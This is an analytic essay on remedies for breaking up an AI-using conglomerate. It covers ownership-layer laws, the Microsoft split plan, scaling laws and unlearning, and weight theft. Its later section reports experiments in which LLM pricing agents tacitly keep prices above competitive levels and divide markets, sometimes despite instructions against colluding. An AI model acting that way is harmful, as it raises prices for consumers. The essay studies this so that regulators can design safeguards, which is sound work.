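American business groups controlled 55 per cent of the country's non-financial corporate assets in 1932 and 9 per cent in 1950. A 1935 law limited utility holding companies to two layers of companies and forced them to sell businesses outside a single industry or in states that were not adjacent. The law covered only utilities, but a tax on dividends between companies also affected other groups. If a tax takes a tenth of each dividend as it moves up a layer, about 66 per cent is left after four layers. Owners could avoid the tax by holding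 more than 85 per cent of a subsidiary, but that required much more capital. A 1940 law also restricted investment companies that tried to manage the companies they partly owned. In this account, ordinary antitrust cases contributed little to the decline.

In 2013, Israel passed a law that limited business groups to two layers and barred large groups from owning both major financial and major non-financial businesses. The number of groups fell from 34 in 2008 to 13 in 2019, but the law explains only part of the decline, which began before it passed. Many owners complied by buying out the minority shareholders of a listed subsidiary or merging it with another of their companies, which reduced the number of layers but left the same family running the same businesses.

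South Korea mainly tried to improve how its groups treated small shareholders. It required clearer accounts, made large companies fill half of their board seats with independent directors, and legalized holding companies in 1999 to make ownership easier to follow. The largest groups kept growing after these reforms. Between 2001 and 2017, the economy grew by about 170 per cent, without adjusting for inflation, while Samsung's assets grew by 570 per cent. Much of Samsung's growth came from the success of its electronics business, so not all of it is evidence of weak rules.

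Hamdani and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they studied only four countries and did not choose them at random. They think the rules that worked applied directly to the structure of groups, stayed in force for a decade or more, and stopped banks from taking the families' place. Political conditions also differed, since the American reforms followed the Depression and had the support of successive Democratic administrations, while Japan was under military occupation.

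A limit on layers of ownership would not affect the example firm, since it owns its divisions outright. The Israeli rule on finance would force it to give up either the lender or its non-financial businesses, and would stop them from reuniting for as long as the rule lasted. It would not stop the shop and the assistant from merging again. Preventing that would take something like the American limit on the range of industries a firm can be in.

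### Reunion through financial distress

Successors can also reunite because one of them is failing. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, warns that AI could have a bust like the railroads did, in which dominant firms absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

The history of the railroads supports the first half of this warning. Northern Securities grew out of the 1893 bankruptcy of the Northern Pacific railway. During the reorganization, the banker J. P. Morgan and James J. Hill, who ran the competing Great Northern, gained influence over the Northern Pacific. In 1901 they put both railways into Northern Securities, the holding company that the Supreme Court later ordered dissolved.

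But financial trouble can also break groups up. In Israel, most sales of group companies to outsiders after 2013 involved troubled groups. Creditors took over several companies, and limits on bank lending made it harder for other groups to buy them. In South Korea, the 1997 crisis destroyed some large groups, including Daewoo, but the biggest survivors ended up with a larger share of the economy. The outcome seems to depend heavily on who still has money when the assets come up for sale.

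In an AI bust, the likeliest buyers would be the technology companies with the most cash. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes consolidation after a bust as a possible outcome. According to the paper, open-weight models could survive a crash and newcomers could build on them, much as railroad tracks remained after their owners went bankrupt. Such models would help a struggling lender replace the shared model, but not the customer records that the shared model had learned from.

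Successors of the example firm would be especially vulnerable to being bought back in their first few years, when they are paying for new systems and may have a less accurate model. Suppose the lender is worth £2 billion to an outside bank but £3 billion to the assistant's owner, who could recombine the lender's records with the assistant's. The assistant's owner would then win an open auction. American law can also allow an otherwise illegal merger if the company being bought is about to fail and has no other buyer that would harm competition less. An enforcer could prepare for this by leaving each successor with enough capital for several bad years and by requiring a failing one to look first for an outside buyer, even one that would pay less.

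### What makes reunion likely

The main warning sign that separated firms will reunite is that the businesses are still worth more together than apart. The Bell companies expected savings from larger networks, and the zaibatsu companies wanted protection from takeovers. Du Pont had less reason to return to General Motors, because it could sell paint to the carmaker without owning its shares. By this measure, the example firm's successors are at high risk of reuniting if pooling their data makes the model much better. The withheld-data test therefore also gives an early estimate of their incentive to reunite.

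Whether they can act on that incentive depends on their owners and on the law. A spin-off that gives the same controlling shareholders a stake in every successor encourages coordination from the start, as it did in 1904 and 1911. Leaving one successor as the main source of finance for the others is also risky. If the example firm's lender financed the shop and the delivery network after the breakup, it could take on the role that the zaibatsu banks had in Japan.

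Ordinary merger control does little to keep successors in different industries apart, because it mainly targets deals that reduce competition between the merging companies. An order to break up the example firm would need its own ban on mergers between successors, and a cap on the combined stake that one successor's owners may hold in another. Capping each owner's stake separately would repeat Japan's mistake. The ban could expire after 15 or 20 years unless the enforcer showed it was still needed, because by then the shared model that justified the breakup would probably be obsolete.

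## Dividing a firm whose businesses share data and a model

How strongly the example firm's successors would want to reunite depends largely on how the breakup handles the pooled data and the shared model. An enforcer has three options. It can split the firm by business line, so that each division leaves with its own data. It can split it by layer, putting the data and the model in one company and the businesses that use them in others. Or it can copy the data and the model's weights, so that every successor starts with the same ones.

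| Cut | Who competes with whom afterwards | Where the advantage ends up |
|---|---|---|
| By business line | Nobody new at first | The part that comes from pooling disappears, and each successor keeps the lead that its own data gives it |
| By layer | Outside lenders and shops can buy the model on the same terms as the former divisions, but the model company has no new rival | In the model company, intact |
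| By copying, one copy for each division | Nobody new at first, though each successor could enter the others' markets | With all four successors, until the copies age |
| By copying, several firms in the same business | The successors compete with one another immediately | With all the successors, while outside rivals still lack it |

If the firm were split by business line, the withheld-data test shows where competition would change. In the earlier example, the lender would identify 70 of every 100 defaulters instead of 80 and lose most of its lead, while the shop would keep almost all of its lead.

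The breakup order must also specify who gets the shared model. If the assistant's company kept it and sold access to the rest, the lender would depend on a supplier that might start making loans too. This would separate the model from every business that uses it except the assistant, which is probably worse than splitting the firm purely by layer or purely by business.

A proper split by layer preserves the model's accuracy if the separated businesses keep sending new records to the model company. It also lets an outside lender buy the same predictions as the lender that the example firm used to own. But the model company remains a monopoly, and the split can raise prices. Suppose customers want 100 − p loans when the price of a loan is p, and lending costs nothing. An undivided firm would earn most by charging 50. After the split, the model company would earn most by charging the lender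 50 for each loan, and the lender would add its own margin and charge customers 75. Customers would take out 25 loans instead of 50, and the two companies together would earn 1,875 instead of 2,500.

Strong competition among lenders would eliminate the second margin, as would charging a fixed yearly fee for the model instead of a fee per loan. Either change would only return the price to its original level of 50.

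If all four divisions get copies of the data and model weights, each starts out about as capable as it was before the breakup. The lender would also have much of what it would need to open a shop, though it is uncertain whether it would. The enforcer can create competitors immediately only by splitting a single business into several successors, as four economists proposed for Microsoft in 2000.

### The plan for three Windows companies

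A US court found that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly in operating systems for standard personal computers. The government asked the court to split Microsoft by layer, with Windows in one company and applications such as Office in another. Litan, Noll and colleagues (2000), economists who worked for neither side, considered such a split the minimum remedy in their *Remedies Brief of Amici Curiae*. It would leave the Windows monopoly intact and place a second powerful company next to it, with the double margin just described. They compared the double margin to the separate tolls charged by robber barons along the Rhine, which nearly stopped traffic on the river. The court would also have to keep ruling on what counted as an operating system to stop the Windows company from taking over other markets.

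They therefore wanted the court to divide the Windows business again, into three companies that would each own full rights to all the Windows code. A court could have Windows copied cheaply, whereas AT&T's network would have cost a competitor at least $100 billion to reproduce. According to *Effective Structural Relief in U.S. v. Microsoft* (Litan and Nordhaus, 2000), three companies are better than two because two often don't compete hard, and the monopoly would return if one of them failed. The brief adds that too many companies would fragment a market with large economies of scale. Each of the three would have started with 31 or 32 per cent of the market.

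The plan also divided the Windows staff equally, which was harder than dealing with the code because managers know who the best engineers are and could put them all in one company. The economists suggested procedures like "you divide, I choose", in which the person who draws up the teams does not choose first. Most of Microsoft's $17 billion in cash would go to the Windows companies or into a reserve for damages claims, so that the applications company couldn't use it to drive out rivals. Major shareholders would have to give up their shares in the Windows companies. For a few years, the court would also ban mergers among the successor companies and limit their hiring of one another's employees.

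Critics worried most that the three versions of Windows would become incompatible, so software developers would have to adapt every program to each of them. The economist Stan Liebowitz estimated that this would cost an average of $4.8 billion a year for each new operating system. Litan and colleagues had not checked the figure, but they replied that Americans spent $241 billion on computers and software in 1999, so a 4 per cent improvement in value would cover the cost of two more systems. They also expected the companies to keep their versions compatible, because customers want an operating system that runs many programs.

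The same pull towards a single standard could also lead to one of the three companies winning the whole market. The economists accepted this risk. They did not object to a company winning with a better product, and they thought creating three equal competitors was still more likely than any other remedy to produce lasting competition. On shareholders' losses, they calculated that Microsoft earned 88 per cent after tax on its investments in 1999, compared with an average of 6.7 per cent for American companies in the 1990s. Some of the value shareholders stood to lose therefore came from the illegal monopoly.

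The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a more practical objection to an earlier version of the plan, writing that nobody had any idea how to share employees and contracts equally. The economists only partly answer this in their brief, which they call an "artist's sketch", and they leave the details to specialists. The judge ordered the two-way split instead, and it never took effect, so nobody knows whether the three companies would have stayed equal.

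An enforcer could combine the same two cuts for the example firm by moving the data and model into a separate layer and then copying that layer into three model companies. This would fix the main defect of the layer cut, because a lender could switch suppliers. Fragmentation would probably matter less than for Windows, because a program that sends a model questions in ordinary language can switch models fairly easily, though a lender would have to re-test its credit decisions. The larger difference is that the example firm's model needs a supply of new customer records, while a copy of Windows kept working without one.

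### What a quarter of the data does to a model

Researchers have measured how a language model's performance depends on its size and the amount of data it learns from. The usual formula, called a scaling law, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, which is lower for a better model. For each token (a word or part of one), it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token coming next. N is the number of weights (parameters) in the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the loss that would remain if model size and data were unlimited. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes.

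If a successor trains on a quarter of the data, the data term grows by a factor of 4^b. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated b at about 0.28 in 2022, for a factor of 1.47. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart and estimated b at about 0.37, for a factor of 1.66. They traced the difference partly to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Rounding also mattered, because the 2022 paper gave an exponent of 0.2849 as 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset.

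The table applies these fits to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the same as DeepMind's Chinchilla.

| Fit | Loss with all the data | Loss with a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.94 | 2.01 |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.92 | 1.99 |
| 2024 re-estimate | 1.97 | 2.02 |

The re-estimate has the larger factor but the smaller rise in loss, because limited data accounts for less of the loss in it. A rise of 0.05 to 0.08 means the model gives the correct next token about 5 to 7 per cent less probability on average. By the same formulas, a model with 10 to 18 billion parameters would do equally well if it had all the data, so having only part of the data hurts the successor as much as shrinking its model by three-quarters or more.

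Newer research suggests that the formula needs a correction, because model size and data do not act independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add one more exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

On their main sets of training runs, this reduced prediction errors substantially, and k was between 0.31 and 0.45. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1, the value at which the new formula is the same as the old one, so the table should be roughly right for that model. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, also found that the corrected formula worked better, and that extra data helps large models more than small ones. With their estimates, the 70-billion-parameter model's loss rises from 1.70 to 1.80, a bigger rise than in the table. But this calculation applies their formula to a model 40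 times larger than their largest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. If the pattern holds, a firm that retrains a small model to show what its data is worth will understate what a successor would lose.

An expert witness could easily misjudge how much a model would worsen if a breakup left it with less data. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined 24 published sets of training runs and found that 13, not including the Chinchilla runs, could not be used to cleanly separate the effect of data from that of model size. When researchers increase both in nearly fixed proportion, as companies often do, the results don't show what would happen if only the data shrank. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted curves to four published datasets and extended them to 300 times the computing power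 of the largest run. Curves that fit the data equally well gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss (prediction error) that differed by factors of 14 to 146. A court should therefore ask for a range of estimates and for training runs close to the size of the real model.

The computing power needed to train a model grows with N × D, so the quarter-data model in the table needs only a quarter of the original computing power. If a successor received all the data but still had only that much computing power, its best option would be a smaller model, with a loss of about 1.99 by the printed 2022 fit and 2.02 by the re-estimate. That is hardly better than the loss with a quarter of the data. By this measure, a copy of the data would improve a successor's next model only a little unless the successor could also buy more computing power.

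Loss is a reasonable first guide to general ability, which matters most for the assistant, but a poor guide to credit decisions or delivery routes. It is an average over all kinds of text and treats every token as interchangeable. If the divisions' records made up a fifth of the training data and public text the rest, a lender cut off from the other three divisions' records would have only 15 per cent fewer tokens. The formula would put the rise in loss below 0.01, even if the lender then caught 70 defaulters instead of 80. Loss also leaves out any gain from reinforcement learning.

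### How long a copy lasts

The scaling law takes no account of the age of the data. Suppose that the undivided firm collects new records at a steady pace and that old ones lose value at a constant rate d. Its useful stock stays level, because new records just replace the value that old ones lose. A successor that starts with a full copy but collects only a quarter of the new records has, after t years, a useful stock equal to this share of the undivided firm's:

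1/4 + (3/4)e^(−dt)

The 1/4 is what the successor's own records can sustain, and the rest is the declining value of the records copied from the other divisions. The half-life is the time in which a record loses half its value. After one half-life the successor has 62.5 per cent of the undivided firm's stock, after two it has 44 per cent, and eventually 25 per cent. Without a copy, it would have had 25 per cent from the first day, so copying delays the loss but does not prevent it.

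If the undivided firm would have collected more records each year than the year before, the copy falls behind faster. For growth at rate g, replace d in the formula with d + g. With a half-life of one year and growth of 30 per cent a year, the successor falls to 62.5 per cent after about nine months.

Model quality falls more slowly than the stock of data at first, because each additional record improves the model less when the stock is already large. If the 2022 scaling law applied to these records, about 30 per cent of the eventual rise in the successor's loss would have occurred after one half-life, and a little over half after two. A copy therefore gives the successor time to find other sources of data, or allows time for a continuing exchange of data to begin.

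The result changes if a division mainly needs its own records. Let s be the share of a division's useful data that it collects itself. The formula becomes

s + (1 − s)e^(−dt)

If s is 90 per cent, the division's useful stock never falls below 90 per cent, and copying the other divisions' records makes little difference. The shop is probably like this, since pooling added only one point to its accuracy. Copying would make more difference to the lender. If its accuracy fell in proportion to the loss in value of the other divisions' records, it would catch 80 of every 100 defaulters on the first day, 75 after one half-life and eventually 70. In practice the decline would be uneven, because some of those records stay useful longer than others.

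The enforcer could also create identical successors by dividing the firm's customers instead of its divisions. Three successors would each run an assistant, a shop, a lender and a delivery network for a third of the customers. Each would collect a third as many records, but the evidence from search and retail shows diminishing returns to the amount of data. Each would also keep the variety of the data, because it would still have each customer's questions, purchases, repayments and deliveries together. The three would compete with one another from the first day.

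If only the data mattered, splitting each business among three successor firms would look better than separating the firm by business line whenever its lead comes from the variety of its data. But the split is much harder in other respects. The enforcer would have to divide every depot and vehicle fleet, and one of the three successors might win back the whole market.

### Whether the model can be divided

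An enforcer could divide the firm's model more easily if the firm had built it in separable parts. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a way to do this in *FlexOlmo*. They trained a model on public text and froze it. They then trained a separate component, called an expert, on each of several other datasets, as if each dataset had a different owner. Each expert learned alongside the frozen model so that the two would work together. The researchers then joined the experts into one model, with a router that chooses the most suitable experts for each token. The owners never have to share data, and deleting an expert removes its owner's data from the model. When the researchers deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

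The first version combined experts for mathematics, code and educational text. It averaged 47.8 points on standard tests, against 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computing power as the first version, and 51.5 with about twice as much.

The single experts are a rough guide to what a division could do with only its own data. The mathematics expert did about as well on mathematics as the combined model (50.4 points against 50.7), and the code expert did better on code (22.4 against 17.3). But the code expert averaged only 27.5 over all the tests, well below the public model. A division that stays in its own business may therefore do well without the others' data. Losing that data would hurt the assistant's performance more, because it has to answer questions about anything.

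All the experts in a modular model still depend on the same base model, so every successor would need a copy of it. That is harmless if the base was trained only on public text, but if the example firm had trained it on customer records, deleting experts wouldn't remove the influence of those records. The lender's expert also wouldn't be trained on the shop's records, so it couldn't learn which purchases predict a default. A modular model is easier to divide partly because it gives up some of the benefit of pooling data. FlexOlmo doesn't show how much of that benefit is lost, because its experts learned from different kinds of text, not from different facts about the same people.

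A model trained in the ordinary way has no such separable parts. In a case that will take years, the enforcer could ask the court to make the firm build its next model in modules that can be separated in the breakup.

For an ordinary model, the main alternative to retraining is machine unlearning, which changes a finished model to remove the influence of chosen data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term, defines success as matching a model retrained without that data. Many techniques aim only to change what the model says in response to certain prompts. The difference between these goals is clearest for abilities the model derived from the data, as opposed to passages it memorized. This is a problem for an enforcer because the lender's model gained such an ability from the shop's data. It learned how purchases relate to default, and no single record contains that knowledge.

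*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, likewise finds that some methods try to remove knowledge, while others control behaviour and leave traces of the knowledge inside the model. The result is also hard to check. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), there is usually no retrained model to compare it with, because retraining costs too much and outside auditors can't get the data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes an older technique that divides the training data into shards, so that a deletion requires retraining only part of the model. This technique doesn't help if the firm has already trained its model without sharding.

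These papers mostly address removing selected material from a model that stays in use, where retraining for every request would be impractical. A breakup happens once, and the example firm would retrain its model regularly anyway. The withheld-data test also requires models trained on each division's own records. If the enforcer requires full-size versions, each can serve both as the standard for checking any unlearning and as a successor firm's first model. Retraining therefore looks better for a breakup, with unlearning as a stopgap at most.

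### Carrying out the division

The enforcer first needs an inventory that lists every dataset, who collected it, what customers agreed to, which models were trained on it and which divisions use those models. The firm also holds information outside the models' weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also covers AI agents, concludes that tests on a model cannot establish that data is gone from a whole system. The data may survive in databases that the model searches or in the agents' stored memories, and it may return with a later update. If AI agents run the example firm, their memories could hold much of what one division knows about another's customers, so the inventory has to include those memories.

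Privacy law may rule out giving each successor a full copy of the data. European law generally limits a company to using personal data for the purposes it gave when it collected them. A customer who told the lender her income did not agree to let a delivery company keep it. If the enforcer copied everything to four successors, each would hold records of her loans, purchases and conversations with the assistant, and she would have to ask all four to delete them. A court order might provide a legal basis for the transfer, but not automatically for every later use.

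The enforcer could ask customers for consent, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, and a lender that learns only from the first group's records could misjudge the second. The enforcer could instead remove names and account numbers, but then the records wouldn't show that the shop's customer and the lender's borrower are the same person, and that link is much of the reason for pooling them. Dividing the customers among identical successors avoids most of the problem, because each person's records would go to only one company.

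Copying only the weights exposes much less data, but still some. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried to make the models reproduce the rest. The mathematics expert alone reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents and the combined model 0.7 per cent. A model not trained on them reproduced 0.1 per cent, because some text is easy to guess. Loan files are more sensitive than mathematics pages, so even a rate this low could be unacceptable. The researchers recommend that owners of private data use training methods that mathematically limit what a model can reveal about any one record.

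Computing contracts need as much attention as the data, because a shortage of computing power would seriously harm the successors. Each successor should get enough reserved capacity to retrain its model at least once, and cloud providers may have to agree to the transfer. To divide the staff, the enforcer could follow the procedure in the Microsoft plan and keep managers from choosing their own teams. The engineers who prepare training data and judge whether a new model is safe to use are probably the scarcest. A successor that gets the model's weights without these engineers could run the model but would struggle to build its replacement.

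Successors will also need transitional services, mainly the right to keep using the old model while they build their own, much as TSB rented Lloyds' systems. The services should have an end date that allows for at least one failed attempt at retraining. The firm should keep updating each successor's copy of the data until the day the successor leaves. If records lose half their value each year and the separation takes two years, a copy made on the day of the order will have lost three-quarters of its value before the successor uses it independently.

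### More holders of the same weights

Every additional holder of the weights gives thieves another target. If each has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n holders loses them is

1 − 0.98^n

Suppose each firm holding a copy of the model's weights has an independent 2 per cent chance of having them stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is then 2 per cent with one firm and nearly 8 per cent with four. Over five years, it is about 10 and 33 per cent. The 2 per cent is an illustration, and the real risk could grow faster than the number of holders, because new companies have less money and experience to put into security. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and whoever has them can train away the model's safeguards.

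The danger of the shared model being stolen depends on how far ahead of other models it is. Theft adds little danger if anyone can download a similar model a few months later, as has recently been the case. But if the shared model is well ahead at something like breaking into computer systems, the enforcer has a good reason not to give four companies a copy.

A conglomerate that spins off its lending business may not need to give it a copy of the shared model. The lender has to judge borrowers, which it can do without a model that also writes software. The conglomerate could train a small credit model for it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The lender would leave with most of what it uses, and the number of companies holding the weights of the most powerful models would stay the same.

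## Keeping the successors apart when AI runs them

A successor with its own data and model could still grow into a new conglomerate. It could also keep acting in step with the other successors after it gets new owners. AI management might make both easier, so a breakup order has to account for both.

### Whether AI management makes firms larger

Firms stop growing partly because good managers are scarce and large organisations are hard to coordinate. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that AI would loosen these limits, because a firm could copy, merge and scale up AI managers and workers in ways it can't with people. Patel expects fully automated firms to grow and coordinate faster than any firm has before. The example firm could open a fifth division by copying the AI that runs its best one.

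Cheap AI could also make firms smaller. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using markets shapes how firms organise themselves. A firm that buys from outsiders has to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that suppliers keep to them. AI agents could do much of this at very low cost, and the paper predicts large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. For example, a shop that can easily contract for deliveries has less reason to own a delivery network.

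Both arguments assume that AI becomes good at office work, so the disagreement is about which cost falls further. Let m be the cost of managing an activity inside the firm, and t the cost of arranging it by contract. Other things equal, the firm keeps the activity if

m < t

Suppose managing its own deliveries costs the firm £6 million a year, and arranging them by contract would cost £8 million. If AI cuts both costs by three-quarters, the firm keeps its delivery network but saves only £0.5 million a year. If AI cuts the cost of managing by half and the cost of contracting by three-quarters, managing deliveries costs £3 million and contracting for them costs £2 million, so the firm would do better to sell the network.

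Patel's argument also depends on copied managers working well in businesses they weren't built for. And if rivals can get equally good AI managers, the argument doesn't explain why one firm would outgrow the rest.

The case for smaller firms depends on contracts that can specify what the buyer wants. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to find it easier to act for somebody selling a house, who mostly cares about price and speed, than for a buyer, who may care about dozens of things. Like the house seller's task, buying parcel delivery is fairly simple. Buying access to another company's customer records is harder, because their value depends on what a model will learn from them. AI could therefore make delivery contracts cheap to arrange well before data contracts, but the example firm's businesses stay together because they share data.

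Tracking value added as a share of sales is one way to tell which argument is right, because the share is high for a firm that does most things itself. Patel's argument would look stronger if firms that handed management to AI entered more industries and their share rose relative to similar firms that hadn't. A falling share would favour the case for smaller firms. Nobody can make this comparison yet, because the businesses that AI manages are single shops.

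How a successor grows matters more to an enforcer than whether it grows. Customers gain another shop to choose from if AI managers let the lender open a new one, but not if the lender buys the example firm's old shop.

### Acting together without a common owner

The successors could coordinate while staying legally separate if they all used the same model to set prices. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson et al., 2025) analyses firms whose predictions about what each customer will pay are correlated because the firms train on similar data or start from similar pre-trained models. In the paper's mathematical model, consumers become worse off as the correlation rises. Whether the firms have broken the law depends on how the correlation came about.

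A shared supplier can have a similar effect even if each successor has its own pricing staff. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on leases and occupancy, and that its software used the data to align their rents. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

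Successors could also share a model's outputs after they stop sharing data. If the assistant's company sent the lender a score for each loan applicant, the score could contain much of the information the lender once got from the pooled records. Long service contracts are a different risk, because a lender that must buy all its predictions from the assistant's company for 15 years still depends on that company, even though the two are legally separate.

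Most successors of a conglomerate sell different things, so at first they have no competing prices to align. The first danger is that they stay out of one another's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested this with AI agents that ran two firms, each able to sell the same two products. The agents couldn't communicate, but they divided the market, with each firm withdrawing from the product the other could make more cheaply. Some specialisation makes sense when costs differ, but here it left customers with little choice of seller. The example firm's lender and shop would already be specialised, so they could keep their markets divided just by not entering each other's.

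### What the pricing experiments found

Price coordination becomes a direct concern if the enforcer splits one business into several, or if the successors do enter one another's markets. Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. If a cut leads to competitive prices from then on, a seller gains by keeping its price high when

δ ≥ (D − H) / (D − C)

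Here δ is the value of a pound of profit next period relative to a pound now. H is the seller's profit per period at the high price, D is its profit in the one period when it undercuts the others, and C is its profit per period once prices are competitive. In one simulated market with four sellers, H is 0.20, C is 0.08, and D is 0.34 for a seller that cuts its price by about a quarter, so the threshold is 0.54. A seller that changes its prices every day has a δ close to 1, well above the threshold, because a day's delay barely reduces the value of its profit.

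In 2020, Calvano and co-authors showed that simple software can learn to behave this way. Their pricing programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how profitable each price is. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, punish price cuts and later return to the high price. But they needed long training, and a competitor could exploit them.

Language models don't have the first problem, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged 1.92. The agents charged 1.69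 on average when their instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more. They charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, when their instructions repeated the importance of profit.

The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this concern affected their prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and prices averaged 1.79.

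Two later studies varied how alike the sellers were. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four agents in each market, using the cheapest models from four developers with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

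| Study | Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Two GPT-5.2 agents | 22% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Two identical agents | 22% |
| | Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| | Two agents, one with a model less than half the size | 21% |
| | Three identical agents | 36% |
| | Five identical agents | 3% |
| Lee | Four Claude agents | 44% |
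| | Two Claude and two Gemini agents | 56% |
| | One agent from each of four developers | 6% |

Percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable, because a monopolist would have charged 31 per cent above the competitive price in the first market and 54 per cent above it in Lee's. Comparisons within each study are still useful for designing a breakup. Giving one successor a smaller version of the same model would probably not make it compete harder. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

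Running the successors on models from different developers does not guarantee that they will compete either. In Lee's tests, sellers in mixed Claude and Gemini markets captured 92 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, more than in markets with either model alone. Only the markets with all four models were significantly more competitive than the average single-model market, and that difference was not significant after correcting for the seven combinations tested. Overall, Lee found no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets.

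In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, adding sellers lowered prices, but only from the fourth seller on. Lee's four Claude agents still kept prices high. An enforcer that splits the example firm's shop into three therefore can't assume that the three AI-run shops will compete.

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the risk from a shared model. It analyses two sellers that take pricing advice from the same model, which its developer periodically retrains. If the model's recommendations follow its internal preferences loosely enough, prices end up competitive. If they follow those preferences more closely than a certain threshold, competitive prices are no longer assured. Businesses would normally want a consistent model, but settings that make a model more consistent can push it past that threshold.

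A firm's instructions to its agents are an unreliable safeguard against collusion. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. However, Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should weaken the threat of retaliation, but prices did not change.

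All these markets are much simpler than real ones, because no new seller can enter, costs never change, and each firm sells one product. Real customers may also send their own AI agents to compare thousands of offers, which would make undercutting more profitable. Some researchers think apparent collusion by learning programs can occur because the programs haven't tried enough prices. The cause matters for choosing a fix, though customers pay the high price either way.

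The agents' behaviour also depends on how firms use them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that one kind of agent sustained high prices even when the products were identical and the cheapest seller won every customer, while other ways of using the same models made high prices less stable. Lee cites field research by Assad and co-authors on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software was not a language model. The experiments are good evidence that coordination can happen without anybody planning it, but they can't be used to predict how much the example firm's customers would pay.

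### Terms for the breakup order

Each of the following terms deals with a different way for the successors to come back together.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on re-acquisition | Mergers between successors | One successor buys another's data, staff or contracts piece by piece |
| Line-of-business restriction | Using control of one market to take over another | The assistant's company favours a shop or lender in return for a share of its profits |
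| Limit on common shareholders | Owners who gain when the successors avoid competing | The same investors choose directors at several successors |
| Separate models | Matching decisions, and leaks through shared training | Prices or credit decisions move together for no reason in costs or demand |
| Audits of pricing systems | Agents that keep prices high without an agreement | Prices stay up when costs fall |
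| End date for transitional services | Lasting dependence on a former sister company | Repeated extensions, and no trial of running alone |

The re-acquisition ban should cover exclusive licences as well as shares and assets. A permanent, exclusive licence to the lender's records would give the assistant's company most of what made the lender worth buying.

Line-of-business restrictions need more care, because they can also block market entry that would help customers. For the example firm, a rule narrower than the AT&T decree's restrictions would be enough. The company that runs the assistant controls many customers' access to shops, so it should not own a shop. The lender controls nothing that a rival shop needs, so the order should let it open one.

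Limiting common ownership of the successors matters most once they start to compete. Suppose the lender could earn £10 million by opening a shop, but this would cost the existing shop £15 million. An investor who owns 10 per cent of both would lose £0.5 million, while an investor in the lender alone would gain. The enforcer can check board papers for this problem, especially if directors reject a profitable entry plan without giving a commercial reason.

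The successors should have separate training data and updates, as well as separate copies of the model. Two successors that start with the same weights will probably make similar decisions until they retrain. If they buy from one developer that trains on its customers' queries, information could pass between them through the model. Fish and colleagues excluded their agents' queries from training to rule this out, and left open how serious the risk is. A developer that supplies two competing successors should at least have to exclude their queries from training too.

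The RealPage settlement is one example of such a rule. With narrow exceptions, RealPage's software may not use private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. RealPage may train models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and must set their own limits for accepting one automatically. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the Justice Department can extend by up to 18 months. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in May 2026.

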